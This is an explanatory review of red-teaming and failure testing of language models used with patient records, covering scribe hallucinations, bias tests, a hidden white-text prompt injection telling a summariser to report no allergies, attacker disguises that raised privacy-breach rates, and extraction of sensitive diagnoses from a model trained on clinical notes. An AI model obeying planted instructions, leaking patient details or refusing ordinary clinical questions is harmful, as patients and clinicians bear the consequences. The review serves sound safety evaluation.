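# Adversarial and Failure Testing of Language Models That Handle Patient Records

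## How language models use patient records and how they fail

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital or practice keeps on a patient, containing notes, diagnoses, medicines, test results and letters. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write parts of these records, summarise them for clinicians and are trained on them. Adversarial and failure testing tries to find where such a system fails, often by deliberately making it fail, before a failure affects a patient. Four failures get most of the attention: leaking information about a patient, writing false or incomplete documentation, serving some patients worse than others, and following instructions that somebody planted in the material the model reads.

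### What is in a record

Research databases show clearly what an EHR contains, because their documentation lists every table. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes data copied from the systems of one Boston hospital: the patient's age and sex, moves between wards, orders for drugs and scans, doses given, laboratory values, bacterial cultures, bedside measurements from intensive care, and up to 39 billed diagnoses per stay. Most of this is structured, with each value stored in a field beside a time. The rest is free text, which is the part language models are used for. Nearly every US hospital now has an EHR system; ONC's *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024*, a US government brief, calls adoption "ubiquitous".

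Many clinicians write up a visit in the SOAP format. The "subjective" section records what the patient reports, "objective" covers what the clinician finds on examination and in test results, "assessment" gives what the clinician thinks is wrong, and "plan" sets out what happens next. SOAP is only a convention, and headings vary between notes. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) shows two notes that record the same past illnesses, one under a separate heading and the other within the general history. A program that compares notes heading by heading would wrongly mark those illnesses as missing. Yim and colleagues therefore merge the headings into four blocks (subjective, examination, results, and assessment and plan) before scoring.

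### How a model meets the record

The most visible use is writing. An AI scribe, or ambient scribe, records the conversation between patient and clinician and turns it into a draft note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, in which the clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, which follows a rollout in England, reports that scribes can also produce patient letters, referrals and discharge letters, and can fill in fields in the EHR if they are directly connected to it.

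Adoption has been quick, though each figure measures something different. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study from Emory University, looked at the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest EHR vendor, and classed 62.6% of them as adopters of an AI scribe in June 2025. That count is generous because it includes any hospital whose parent health system had installed a scribe, or started to, anywhere. Surveys of individual physicians report much lower figures. Doximity, a professional network for US physicians, found that 29% used scribes or other voice-based documentation tools in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes. In Britain, *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003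 general practitioners in August 2025 and found that 14% used a scribe and another 39% planned to start soon. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that more than half of US physicians use AI daily, but that figure covers AI of every kind, including literature search.

Models also read patient charts, condensing years of notes and results into a one-page summary for clinicians who have only minutes to read them. This use has grown faster than scribing. In the American Medical Association survey, the share of physicians using chart summaries rose from 12% in 2024 to 28% in early 2026.

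Developers also train models on records, which can improve the notes the models write. *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022) compared several programs that turn a consultation into a note. Two general-purpose summarisers did no better than a baseline that picked fifteen sentences at random. A version further trained on 8,000 real transcripts and notes scored highest on every measure. Today's models are stronger and write a passable note without such training, but real records remain the obvious way to teach a model the habits of clinical writing. Some companies hold large numbers of them. Yim and colleagues list a private collection of 802,000 real conversations with their notes.

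Finally, a model can act as an agent, taking steps in other software such as placing an order, booking a test or sending a message. There are few figures on agents inside record systems. The closest uses in the American Medical Association survey are drafting replies to patients' messages and automating requests for insurers' approval. Drafting was used by 19% of physicians, but it falls short of an agent's work because a physician reads and sends the reply. About four in ten of the physicians who considered automated approval requests relevant either had them or expected to within the year.

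### One visit, four failures

Take an invented patient, Anna Keller, who is 71 and sees her family doctor about dizziness on standing. It began two weeks ago, she tells him, just after a hospital doctor doubled her ramipril, a blood pressure drug. She has stopped her daily aspirin because it hurt her stomach. She mentions that penicillin once gave her a rash, and that since her husband died her daughter has had to help her wash. The doctor measures her blood pressure at 104/62, halves the ramipril and asks her to come back in a fortnight. An AI scribe drafts this note:

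> Subjective: Dizziness on standing for two weeks, since ramipril increase. Denies chest pain.
>
> Objective: BP 104/62. Heart sounds normal.
>
> Assessment: Dizziness, probably due to ramipril.
>
> Plan: Halve ramipril. Review in two weeks.

The note reads well, but it contains two hallucinations, meaning content that the source (here the conversation) does not support. Nobody asked about chest pain, and the doctor never listened to her heart. The aspirin and the penicillin rash are omissions, meaning clinically relevant facts that the source contains but the note lacks.

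Definitions of hallucination vary. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a review of 44 studies, cites a scheme with three types of hallucination, in which output contradicts the input, itself, or medical knowledge. An unsupported but plausible addition such as "Heart sounds normal" fits none of these types, so checking whether the input supports each statement suits clinical notes better than checking for contradictions. The review also describes a severity scale that runs from 0 for the worst errors to 1 for a correct statement, and it classes both leaving out a disease and inventing one as "catastrophic". Other testers count omissions separately, so two teams could grade the same notes and publish quite different hallucination rates.

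Unequal treatment rarely shows in a single note. Suppose a tester changes Mrs Keller to Mr Keller in the transcript, adjusts the pronouns and the late spouse to match, changes nothing else and runs the scribe again. The new note includes his need for help with washing, which Mrs Keller's note above omitted. One pair proves little, because a model's wording varies from run to run. If the gap persists over hundreds of pairs, the scribe is omitting from women's notes a fact that decides how much care they get.

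An attacker can manipulate a model through the records it reads. For example, a letter from a private clinic in Mrs Keller's file could contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI reading it to report no allergies. If a chart summariser follows that instruction, it has fallen for prompt injection, which is text hidden in the material a model reads and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. An attacker can also plant false information instead of an instruction, such as a record of a test that never took place, for the model to repeat and build on.

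Leakage is the failure that patients are least likely to discover. If the scribe's vendor trains its next model on the practice's notes, a stranger who types in a few facts about a 71-year-old widow on ramipril might get back the rest of her history, because the model has memorised her record as well as the general pattern of such cases. Leaks can also happen without any training, when a system puts one patient's details in another's letter. The leaked details are protected health information, which is the term HIPAA, the US health privacy law, uses for health information that can be linked to an identifiable person.

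### Why an error in the record lasts

Mrs Keller's note stays in her file with the doctor's signature on it, whereas a chatbot's mistake may disappear when the user closes the window. The signature makes "heart sounds normal" look like something the doctor heard, and a cardiologist who reads it next year has no way to tell it from a real finding. Johnson and colleagues report that trained staff at the Boston hospital assign the billed diagnoses after reviewing the signed notes. A false phrase can therefore become a diagnosis code and then an entry in a research database.

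Copying makes this worse. Clinicians often start today's note from the last one, and a phrase copied into three notes looks like three separate observations. A chart summariser that reads all three is likely to include it. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the evidence here consists of complaints rather than counts of copied errors. Yim and colleagues mention in passing that critics fault electronic notes for excessive copying and pasting. A nurse quoted in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* makes the same complaint about doctors' notes and hopes that scribes will help.

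The safeguard is the clinician who reviews the draft before signing it. This review works best on errors that look odd. It works less well on an erroneous normal finding in a patient who seems well, because the finding looks plausible, and on an omission, because there is no text to check.

### How testers measure failure

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Basu and Huynh found it in seven of their 44 studies and report that it turned up weaknesses that other methods missed. It is good at showing that a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common the failure is, since the testers pick cases they expect to go wrong. A counterfactual test, like the switch from Mrs to Mr Keller, changes one detail and checks whether the output changes.

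Someone then has to grade the outputs. Grading by clinicians is slow and expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. The judge also makes mistakes, which end up in the results unless the team checks a sample of its grades against human grades.

Human graders disagree too, which is why careful studies report agreement between raters. The raw percentage flatters. If two reviewers each flag 10% of sentences as false, purely at random, they will still agree on 82% of sentences, mostly because both leave them alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

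κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 91% observed agreement the reviewers get (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. Five bad notes in a sample of 50 is a rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Fifty bad notes in 500 is also 10%, but the interval narrows to roughly 8% to 13%. Even if a sample of 50 has no bad notes, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. Any comparison of two scribes based on a few dozen notes each is subject to similar uncertainty.

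The AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. For example, a tester checking whether a model's training data included a given patient might use a score that should be higher for patients who were in the data. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen training patient scores higher than a randomly chosen patient whose records the developers held out of training. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

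Positive predictive value (PPV), a more practical measure, is the share of flagged items that are true positives. It depends heavily on how rare true cases are. For example, a detector might catch 90% of false sentences and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. In 1,000 sentences of which 20 are false, it would flag 18 false ones and 49 sound ones, so its PPV would be 27%. Its AUROC would look excellent, but clinicians would waste time checking nearly three out of four alarms.

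### What testers use in place of live records

Hospitals cannot give recordings and charts to everyone who wants to test a model. Consent is difficult to collect, and Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues note that removing identifying details from audio is especially hard. Most published tests therefore use substitutes, each of which lacks some features of real patient data.

PriMock57, a dataset that Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues built at the British company Babylon, uses actors instead of patients. Seven clinicians held 57 video consultations, averaging nine minutes, with 57 people who had each studied a case card giving the symptoms, background and medicines of the patient they played. The clinicians wrote their notes in SOAP format. The cards are useful to testers because they record what was wrong with each "patient". But most of the participants were between 25 and 45, and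 the cases are everyday complaints such as urinary infections, migraine and stomach upsets. The dataset has few patients like Mrs Keller, who takes several drugs and also has a hospital doctor.

ACI-Bench, from Yim and colleagues at Microsoft, Nuance and the University of Washington, is larger, with 207 encounters, and began as marketing material. In 112 of the encounters, a doctor and a volunteer acted out a visit from a list of symptoms, and medical experts wrote the other transcripts. An automatic system drafted the notes and people with medical training rewrote them. The demonstration notes contained details invented for realism, such as blood pressures, normal examination findings and the line "All questions were answered". Four annotators marked whatever the conversation did not support so that a program could delete it. Their agreement on which passages to mark was 0.85, where 1 is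 perfect agreement.

That cleaning makes ACI-Bench convenient for testing but somewhat neater than real visits. Yim and colleagues compared 20 of its encounters with 163 real family medicine visits. The real notes were longer, at 683 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 492, and the real conversations were longer too. Annotators could trace 95% of the note sentences in ACI-Bench to something said during the visit, compared with 84% in the real notes. Part of the difference is material that clinicians legitimately take from the examination or the chart. A tester who checks real notes only against the transcript will wrongly label such material as hallucinated, and is unlikely to discover this problem by testing on ACI-Bench.

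MIMIC-IV, by contrast, contains de-identified records from real adult patients admitted to the emergency department or intensive care at the Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. De-identification means removing names, dates and other identifiers to make patients harder to identify, and Johnson and colleagues followed a HIPAA rule that lists 18 kinds of identifier. They ran two algorithms over the free text and put three underscores in place of anything either one detected. They shifted each patient's dates by a private offset that preserves the intervals between them, so a woman who was 50 when admitted in 2012 may appear as a 50-year-old admitted in 2150. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement to get access.

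MIMIC covers only very sick patients at one hospital, and its only notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports. It also limits leakage tests, because a model trained on it cannot reveal names that were never in the data. Testers have to check whether a patient's clinical details reappear instead. None of the three datasets includes both a conversation and the same patient's earlier chart, so they cannot be used to test whether a scribe mixes up Mrs Keller's old notes with what she says during a visit.

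## Red-teaming medical chatbots by hand and by machine

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first public red-teaming exercises in medicine, a workshop at Stanford University where 80 clinicians, students and engineers tried to make ChatGPT fail. Each team included both clinical and technical people. They wrote requests that a doctor might type, such as drafting a treatment plan, summarising a note or extracting billing codes from it, using invented patient notes supplied by the organisers. Participants could not use crude provocations, such as telling the model to play a racist doctor.

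The workshop produced 376 prompts. Chang and colleagues ran them through GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access in late 2023 and through GPT-4o in September 2024, producing 1,504 responses in total. Two of six medical students graded each response, and a third broke ties. They judged 303 responses (20.1%) inappropriate. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate at 25.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 20.4%, GPT-4 with internet access at 17.8% and GPT-4 at 16.5%. About half of the inappropriate responses (156) contained a hallucination, 101 contained biased content, 71 contained unsafe advice and 31 contained a privacy breach. Some responses fell into more than one category.

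These models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current systems, and like the results of any red-teaming exercise, they never measured error rates in everyday use. The examples remain more useful, especially those that involve notes. One fictional patient had a caesarean section in her surgical history, and the model stated that she had never been pregnant. When asked to fill the gaps in patient notes, GPT-4 added social histories that the request had not called for. It described a young woman who had just arrived from China as a computer programmer who shares a flat with a cousin, gave a White patient a supportive husband and two children, and described a Black patient as a divorced man who lives alone.

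Privacy failures depended on how the request was phrased. The models said it was not acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place, but GPT-4 wrote a letter telling a man that he has brain cancer when a user asked for one to leave in the lobby of his workplace. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a discredited race adjustment in kidney tests. The models usually added a caveat when asked about the adjustment directly, but usually omitted it when asked to do the calculation. Testers who only ask a model about the rules will therefore miss many violations.

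### What an update changes

The most quoted finding, as the abstract states it, is that 21.5% of the responses that were appropriate with GPT-3.5 became inappropriate in later models. The share is actually 29%, because GPT-3.5 answered 279 prompts appropriately and 81 of those later received an inappropriate answer. The abstract's figure is 81 divided by all 376 prompts. The 81 includes every prompt that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately and at least one of the three later versions did not, since all four versions answered only 198 of the 279 appropriately.

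Many answers also improved in later versions. Of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 got wrong, all but 12 were answered correctly by at least one later version.

Chang and colleagues describe only one run per prompt and version, so the study cannot separate failures caused by updates from random variation between runs. A model that never changed but gave a bad answer at random one time in ten would fail at least once in three attempts on 27% of prompts (1 − 0.9³), which is close to the 29% observed.

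Retesting after each update is still worthwhile. A hospital that moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have seen the overall error rate fall by about a third, but could still have received a bad answer on a task it had already checked and approved. Newer models are also not always better on average. GPT-4o gave 77 inappropriate responses compared with GPT-4's 62, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Hospitals should therefore keep their test prompts, run each one several times before and after an update, and compare the two sets of answers.

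*The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-phase red-teaming procedure from the Mayo Clinic: planning, gathering information and writing prompts, execution, and evaluation, with retesting as models and guidelines change. In its worked example, the tester plays a senior physician who has cleared a woman with badly controlled diabetes for cosmetic nose surgery, which ought to wait. The model mentioned that better blood sugar control would be ideal but left the decision to the senior physician, and the testers marked it down for deferring to rank. The example covers only one answer to one prompt, and a validation study of the procedure was still under way when the paper was published. The procedure is mainly useful as a checklist for clinicians who have never done this kind of testing.

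### Handing the attack to a program

Eighty people can write a few hundred prompts by hand. Once those prompts are public, developers can also train on them, deliberately or not, which raises scores without making the models safer. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tackle both problems with a system called DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic), in which language models write new attacks for each run. They tested 15 models, plus a sixteenth in one part of the study, for robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination. A full sweep costs roughly $33 to $42 in model fees.

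The robustness test shows the machinery best. It starts from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, on which the models had a median score of 86%. The steps are:

1. The program tells the model that more than one option may be correct, which alone lowers the median to 80%. It then samples 100 questions that the model answered correctly.
2. An attacking agent, built on OpenAI's o3, picks one of six fixed ways to alter the question, or a combination of them.
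3. The model answers the altered question, and the program compares the answer with the new answer key.
4. If the answer is right, the attacker looks back at what has failed so far and tries something else, always starting again from the original question. In the first three rounds it may combine two alterations at most, and after that it may stack more.
5. The attack ends at the first wrong answer or after five rounds.

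The answer key shows whether each response is correct, so no language model is needed to grade them. The weak point is that the altered questions may be unfair, and two physicians checked samples of them. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a longer preprint by Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), also rates how closely each alteration resembles something that happens in a clinic.

| Alteration | What changes | Realism | Valid in the physicians' check |
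|---|---|---|---|
| Negated answer | "None of the options" replaces the correct choice | Low | Treated as 100% (fixed rule) |
| Inverted question | The model must pick every option that is wrong | Low | 96% |
| Extra choices | Eight or nine options instead of four or five | Low | 86% |
| Irrelevant detail | An aside about, say, a relative or a pet | Medium | Treated as 100% |
| Biasing sentences | Three remarks that favour a wrong answer | High | No figure for exam questions |
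| Impossible value | A reading no patient could have, plus an option to report it | High | 97% |

### Ninety-four per cent of correct answers overturned

The attacker overturned 94% of the answers that the models had first got right, a figure that Pan and colleagues call a median in the text and a mean in a caption. The preprint lists differences between models that fit a median of 94% and a mean nearer 91%. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most resistant, with 69% of its answers overturned. Gemma-3, Llama-4-Scout and HuatuoGPT had all of their hundred answers overturned.

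Much of this apparent collapse of medical knowledge comes from the test's rules, which give the attacker up to five tries and require only one success. Inverting the question, when used alone, succeeded 60% of the time on average. Three independent attempts at that rate would succeed on 94% of questions (1 − 0.4³), and nearly all the models did fail within three rounds. The calculation is only an illustration, because the attempts in DAS are not independent and the attacker varies its methods, but it shows how a moderate weakness becomes a near-certain failure if the attacker can keep trying.

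The inverted question is also harder than the one the model had passed. The model must now find all four options that are not the best treatment, instead of the one that is, and the program counts three out of four as wrong. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 failed because it chose only three of the four. Pan and colleagues take such errors as a sign that models match surface patterns instead of reasoning. That may be partly right, but a careful student who misread the instruction would fail in the same way, and clinicians don't ask scribes to list every wrong diagnosis.

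Flawed questions also raise the 94% figure, though they cannot explain one so high. The physicians rejected 14 of 100 questions with extra choices, which can happen when one of the new options is also defensible. The attacker stops as soon as it records a "wrong" answer, so flawed questions are probably more common among its successes than among altered questions in general.

The realistic alterations deserve more attention than the total. An impossible value represents a typing error in a chart, and the biasing sentences represent a colleague's or patient's mistaken belief. The paper is inconsistent about the biasing sentences, describing them as highly effective on exam questions in the results section but ineffective on them in the discussion.

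Pan and colleagues also ran a test without repeated attempts, using 192 cases from HealthBench, a collection of open-ended health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and the six models that did best on those cases. For each case, the attacker found a criterion the model had satisfied and rewrote the user's message once to make the model violate it. This succeeded in 76% of cases on average. GPT-4.1 did the grading and agreed with physicians on 189 of 197 sample items. This result is harder to dismiss than the exam figure because the test used no inverted questions or second attempts, although the attacker could still see the criterion it was targeting.

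### Would the same question have got a different answer anyway?

When a model answers a question correctly but gets an altered version wrong, the alteration may be the cause, or the model's answers to that question may vary anyway. Pan and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next word every time. This removes most of the variation but not all of it, and o3 has no such setting.

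They also repeated the whole robustness test three times on three models. On the exam questions, o3 lost 77.3% of its correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and on the open-ended cases it lost 71.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The results for Qwen3 and MedGemma, Google's medical model, were nearly as steady, so the overall rates are not flukes. But a steady rate does not show how often the model would have failed on the unaltered question, because random errors can also produce a steady rate. The missing control is to ask the original question as many times as the attacker gets to ask altered versions, and to subtract those failures.

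This omission hardly matters for the exam questions, because models that score 80% or more on a familiar test will not lose nine in ten of their correct answers by luck. It matters more for the open-ended cases. The best model earned only 42% of the available points there before any attack, and it may have barely met some criteria that it would have missed on a second run.

### Privacy breaches without an attack

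The privacy test consists of 81 scenarios, each a request that an assistant should refuse or answer with the identifying details removed. They cover eight common kinds of violation, such as sharing more information than necessary, emailing the wrong person or posting about a patient on social media. In one example, a user asks for a sick note that includes the diagnosis, which an employer doesn't need to see.

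On average, the models complied with 86% of these requests. That figure comes from the plain requests, before any agent had altered them, although the discussion section describes it as leaks that "our agents elicited". The finding is therefore more worrying than the paper's wording implies. The objection about repeated tries does not apply, since nobody was trying to trick the models.

Each request ended with an instruction to output only text to copy and paste, without commentary, which might have kept doubts out of the models' responses. When Pan and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate fell only to 84%. Explicitly telling the models to follow HIPAA and its European counterpart, the GDPR, brought the average down to 67%.

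The attacker then targeted the ten models whose breach rates had stayed below 80% after the warning. It used four disguises: vaguer wording, a kindly motive, unrelated extra tasks, and a token reminder about confidentiality placed inside the request. The reminder worked best of the four, succeeding in 49% of attempts on average, perhaps because the model treats privacy as already dealt with. With all four disguises combined, the average breach rate reached 91%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, at 73%, but with only 81 scenarios the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 81%.

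Grading error is a minor concern here. GPT-4o judged whether each response breached privacy, and it agreed with physicians on 186 of 200 responses. The physicians disagreed with each other on only four. A judge built on Anthropic's Claude gave much the same verdicts (kappa 0.905), and a simple program that searches for identifiers matched the physicians 81% of the time.

The choice of scenarios is a bigger limitation. All 81 requests are traps, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score but be useless on a ward. By contrast, when GPT-4 declined to give a dose of a common antidepressant for a 92-year-old woman, Chang and colleagues classed the refusal as inappropriate. A privacy test also needs legitimate requests, such as one for a referral letter that has to contain the diagnosis, to show whether a model can tell them from the traps.

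The user supplied all the patient details in these scenarios, so the test measures whether a model helps someone misuse information they already have. It does not show whether a model would reveal records from its training data.

### One biasing sentence against a change of identity

For the bias test, Pan and colleagues assembled 415 multiple-choice questions about patients, on matters such as urgency and treatment. Each model first answered a neutral version. The attacker then changed one thing at a time, and the program recorded a bias event if the answer changed. Adding one biasing sentence to the clinical note shifted 81% of answers. Adding a detail about the patient's identity, such as low income, ethnicity or homelessness, shifted 24%, as did rewriting the patient's words in another dialect or language and making the patient sound angry, anxious or cheerful.

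The abstract lists the 81% under "fairness tests", but the biasing sentences have nothing to do with who the patient is. They mention, for example, that a senior colleague favours another treatment, or that a recent patient did badly on the one in question. A human doctor might reasonably give such a remark some weight, particularly because the questions deliberately omit much of the clinical detail and, as the discussion acknowledges, have no canonical answers. Some of the shifts are surely bad medicine, but the test can't show how many because it counts any change of answer, whether or not the new answer is worse.

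The 24% for identity is closer to what most people mean by bias, and the missing control matters a great deal here. Each model answered every version five times and the majority answer counted, which deals reasonably well with random variation between runs but not with sensitivity to wording. Models sometimes change their answer when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, and Pan and colleagues describe no harmless rewording to measure this. Three very different edits (identity, language and emotion) all came out between 23.9% and 24.1%. We would expect this if a good part of the effect came from editing the text at all, though it could be a coincidence.

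Two other choices push the rate up. The attacker saw the model's first answer and picked, from a list of 16 labels, the one it predicted was most likely to change that answer. Also, 304 of the 415 questions came from an earlier bias dataset, from which physicians had kept those most likely to expose inequity. The 24% is therefore closer to a worst case over many possible labels than to the effect of being, for example, a Black or a poor patient. An experiment that changes only the patient's gender in real care records, and generates each summary more than once, better measures the effect of a patient's identity in everyday use.

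### Hallucinations on prompts chosen for failure

In the hallucination test, which involves no attacker, Pan and colleagues gave the 15 models 131 prompts and used a detector to check the answers. On average, it found hallucinations in 74% of them.

The prompts come from the Stanford workshop. Pan and colleagues took the cases that Chang and colleagues had flagged for hallucination, dropped 19 unclear ones and kept 131, which they describe as producing hallucinations every time with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 gave only 97 inappropriate responses of any kind, so the prompts cannot all have made both models hallucinate. Most likely each had led at least one version of ChatGPT to do so. Because earlier models had already got these questions wrong, a result of 74% on them does not estimate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. The newer models may have improved, since they gave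 a sound answer to about a quarter of the questions, although the old models might also have got some right on a second try.

The word "hallucination" also covers more here than elsewhere. The detector's seven parts check for false medical facts, bad citations, faulty logic, distorted or neglected context, unsafe advice, ignored instructions and other errors, so an answer in the wrong format could count as a hallucination.

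The paper's headline average of 74% is puzzling. The paper reports averages of 62.6% for nine proprietary models and 72.5% for six open-source ones, and an overall average cannot be higher than both group averages.

The explanation is a correction for the detector's mistakes. To measure those mistakes, Pan and colleagues ran the detector on the 131 known hallucinations and on 129 answers that physicians had vetted as close to ideal. It caught 83.2% of the hallucinations (its recall), and 79.8% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations (its PPV). We can use these two figures to calculate its specificity, the share of sound answers it correctly leaves unflagged. The detector caught 109 of the 131 hallucinations. If those 109 make up 79.8% of all flags, it flagged about 137 answers, of which about 28 were sound. That is about 21% of the 129 sound answers, so the specificity is about 79%.

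The Rogan-Gladen estimator, a formula from epidemiology for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, turns the flagged rate into an estimate of the true one:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Weighting the two group averages by the number of models gives a flagged rate of 66.6%. Put into the formula, this becomes

(0.666 + 0.786 − 1) / (0.832 + 0.786 − 1) = 0.452 / 0.618 = 0.73

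The correction raises the estimated hallucination rate because so many of the answers are hallucinations. If 730 of 1,000 answers were hallucinations, the detector would miss 123 and raise 58 false alarms, so it would flag only about 665. In a set with few hallucinations, false alarms would outnumber misses, and the correction would lower the estimate.

That gives 73%, one point below the headline figure. The detector's reported accuracy of 81.9% implies a slightly higher specificity of 80.6%, which raises the result to 74%. The Methods section confirms that the published chart shows corrected results. It does not state outright that the group averages are uncorrected, but the preprint's figures for two models suggest they are. The text gives a rate of 65.1% for MedGemma and 80.2% for QwQ-32B, an open model from China, a difference of 15 points. The statistical appendix lists this difference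 as 24 points, which matches 15 divided by 0.638, the formula's denominator at the higher specificity.

The arithmetic is consistent, but the correction depends on an accurate specificity, which Pan and colleagues measured on near-ideal answers. Correct answers in real use are often wordier and less tidy, so the detector would probably raise more false alarms on them. If its specificity on such answers were 60%, the same flagged rate would correct to about 62%. Pan and colleagues also included ten of the known hallucinations as examples in the detector's instructions. If those ten were among the 131 used to test it, the measured recall is somewhat too high.

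This detector agrees with physicians less than any other judge in the study, with a kappa of 0.64. A version built on Claude reached only 0.37. Checking an answer against a key or a written criterion is easier than deciding whether an open-ended medical answer contains any error at all. Small differences between groups of models, such as 68.7% for those that reason step by step against 64.7% for the rest, mean little when measured with a detector like this.

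### A gentler test of some of the same models

The newest model in the DAS study dates from June 2025, a year before the journal published the study and 18 months ago now, and its rates apply only to the versions tested. The method should carry over to newer models more easily than a fixed list of questions would, because the attacker writes new variants each time. However, it still uses the same six alterations, and a developer could train a model against them.

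A different test design gives very different scores, even for models from the same period. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 690 invented scenarios written by three clinicians, some with misleading wording, missing context or changed demographics. Average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 out of 1, with GPT-5 at 0.98 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.97.

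GPT-4o was tested in all three exercises. It gave an inappropriate response to 20% of the Stanford prompts, the DAS attacker turned 89% of its correct exam answers into wrong ones, and it scored 0.95 in Feier and colleagues' test. The exact versions may differ, but that hardly explains the spread. The Stanford teams wrote each prompt once, and a reviewer failed the whole response for any serious fault. DAS kept attacking until the model failed. Feier and colleagues also used fixed prompts, but they averaged partial credit across seven dimensions, so an answer with one dangerous omission can still score well. None of the three drew its prompts from a sample of clinicians' questions, so the results can't show how often GPT-4o fails in clinical use.

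Feier and colleagues warn against relying on the average. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.97 but scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-5's lowest score was 0.53. For a hospital, that zero matters more than the difference between 0.97 and 0.98, because a single missed emergency can outweigh many good answers.

Their grading also calls for some caution, because all the authors work for one company, John Snow Labs, and GPT-5, one of the models under test, produced the first round of scores. People rechecked about 10% of the outputs, including every high-risk case. Most of their corrections concerned situations such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions, where GPT-5 had tended to score answers too highly when they sounded caring but left out a necessary safety step.

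## Recovering patient details from a model trained on clinical notes

A model trained on real notes might reveal patient details that its user never had. While learning to predict the next token of its training text, it can memorise passages or facts about individual patients. Recovering that material from the model is called extraction.

An early attempt at extraction largely failed. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston database. BERT is a small model that fills in blanks instead of writing text. The database contains no real names, so the researchers inserted invented ones. They gave the model a patient's name and checked which diagnoses it ranked as most likely. It reached an AUROC of 0.61, which is better than chance but well below the 0.93 achieved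 by ranking diagnoses by how common they are. Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the training notes barely helped. Lehman and colleagues warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed.

### An attacker with an appointment reminder

Five years later, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, ran such an attack on a much larger model. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices in the US. The notes still contained names and dates, and training went through the whole collection three times. Every patient had at least one of six diagnoses that can cause serious harm if disclosed: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or a past abortion.

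The researchers then simulated six attackers, each with different information about a patient. The weakest knew only facts an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children. The second also had the patient's name, and the third had all of this plus a list of medicines, from which the researchers had removed any drug that would reveal the diagnosis. The fourth had appointment details: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the clinician's name and the practice's location. A relative who found Mrs Keller's appointment reminder would have nearly all of these details. The two strongest attackers also had the opening of the latest note.

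For each attacker, the model generated a note about the patient, and GPT-5 judged whether the note attributed the sensitive diagnosis to the patient.

| What the attacker has | Mean AUROC, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Public facts, name and medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Appointment details | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
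| Appointment details and reason for visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| The same and the history of the present illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Attempts to recover patient details using only public facts performed near chance. Adding appointment details improved the results greatly, but adding part of the note gave no further improvement on average.

Ronaghi and colleagues counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 30 consecutive tokens that also appears in the patient's own training notes. Thirty tokens is roughly twenty words, so two passages written independently will rarely match for that long unless both come from a template. When the attacker had public facts about the patient, 4.8% of the generated text was copied. When the attacker had appointment details from only one visit, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one copied passage, and those notes drew on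 an average of 2.8 different notes about the patient. For the strongest attacker, 85.6% of the text was copied.

The layout of the request may explain part of the jump. The three weaker attackers supplied background facts and asked for a note, whereas the appointment details appeared as they do at the top of a real note in the training data. That layout is a strong cue for a model trained to continue such notes. Ronaghi and colleagues do not report a test that separates the effects of layout and information. Someone who has the reminder slip but doesn't know the practice's note format might recover less.

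### Template text counted as a leak

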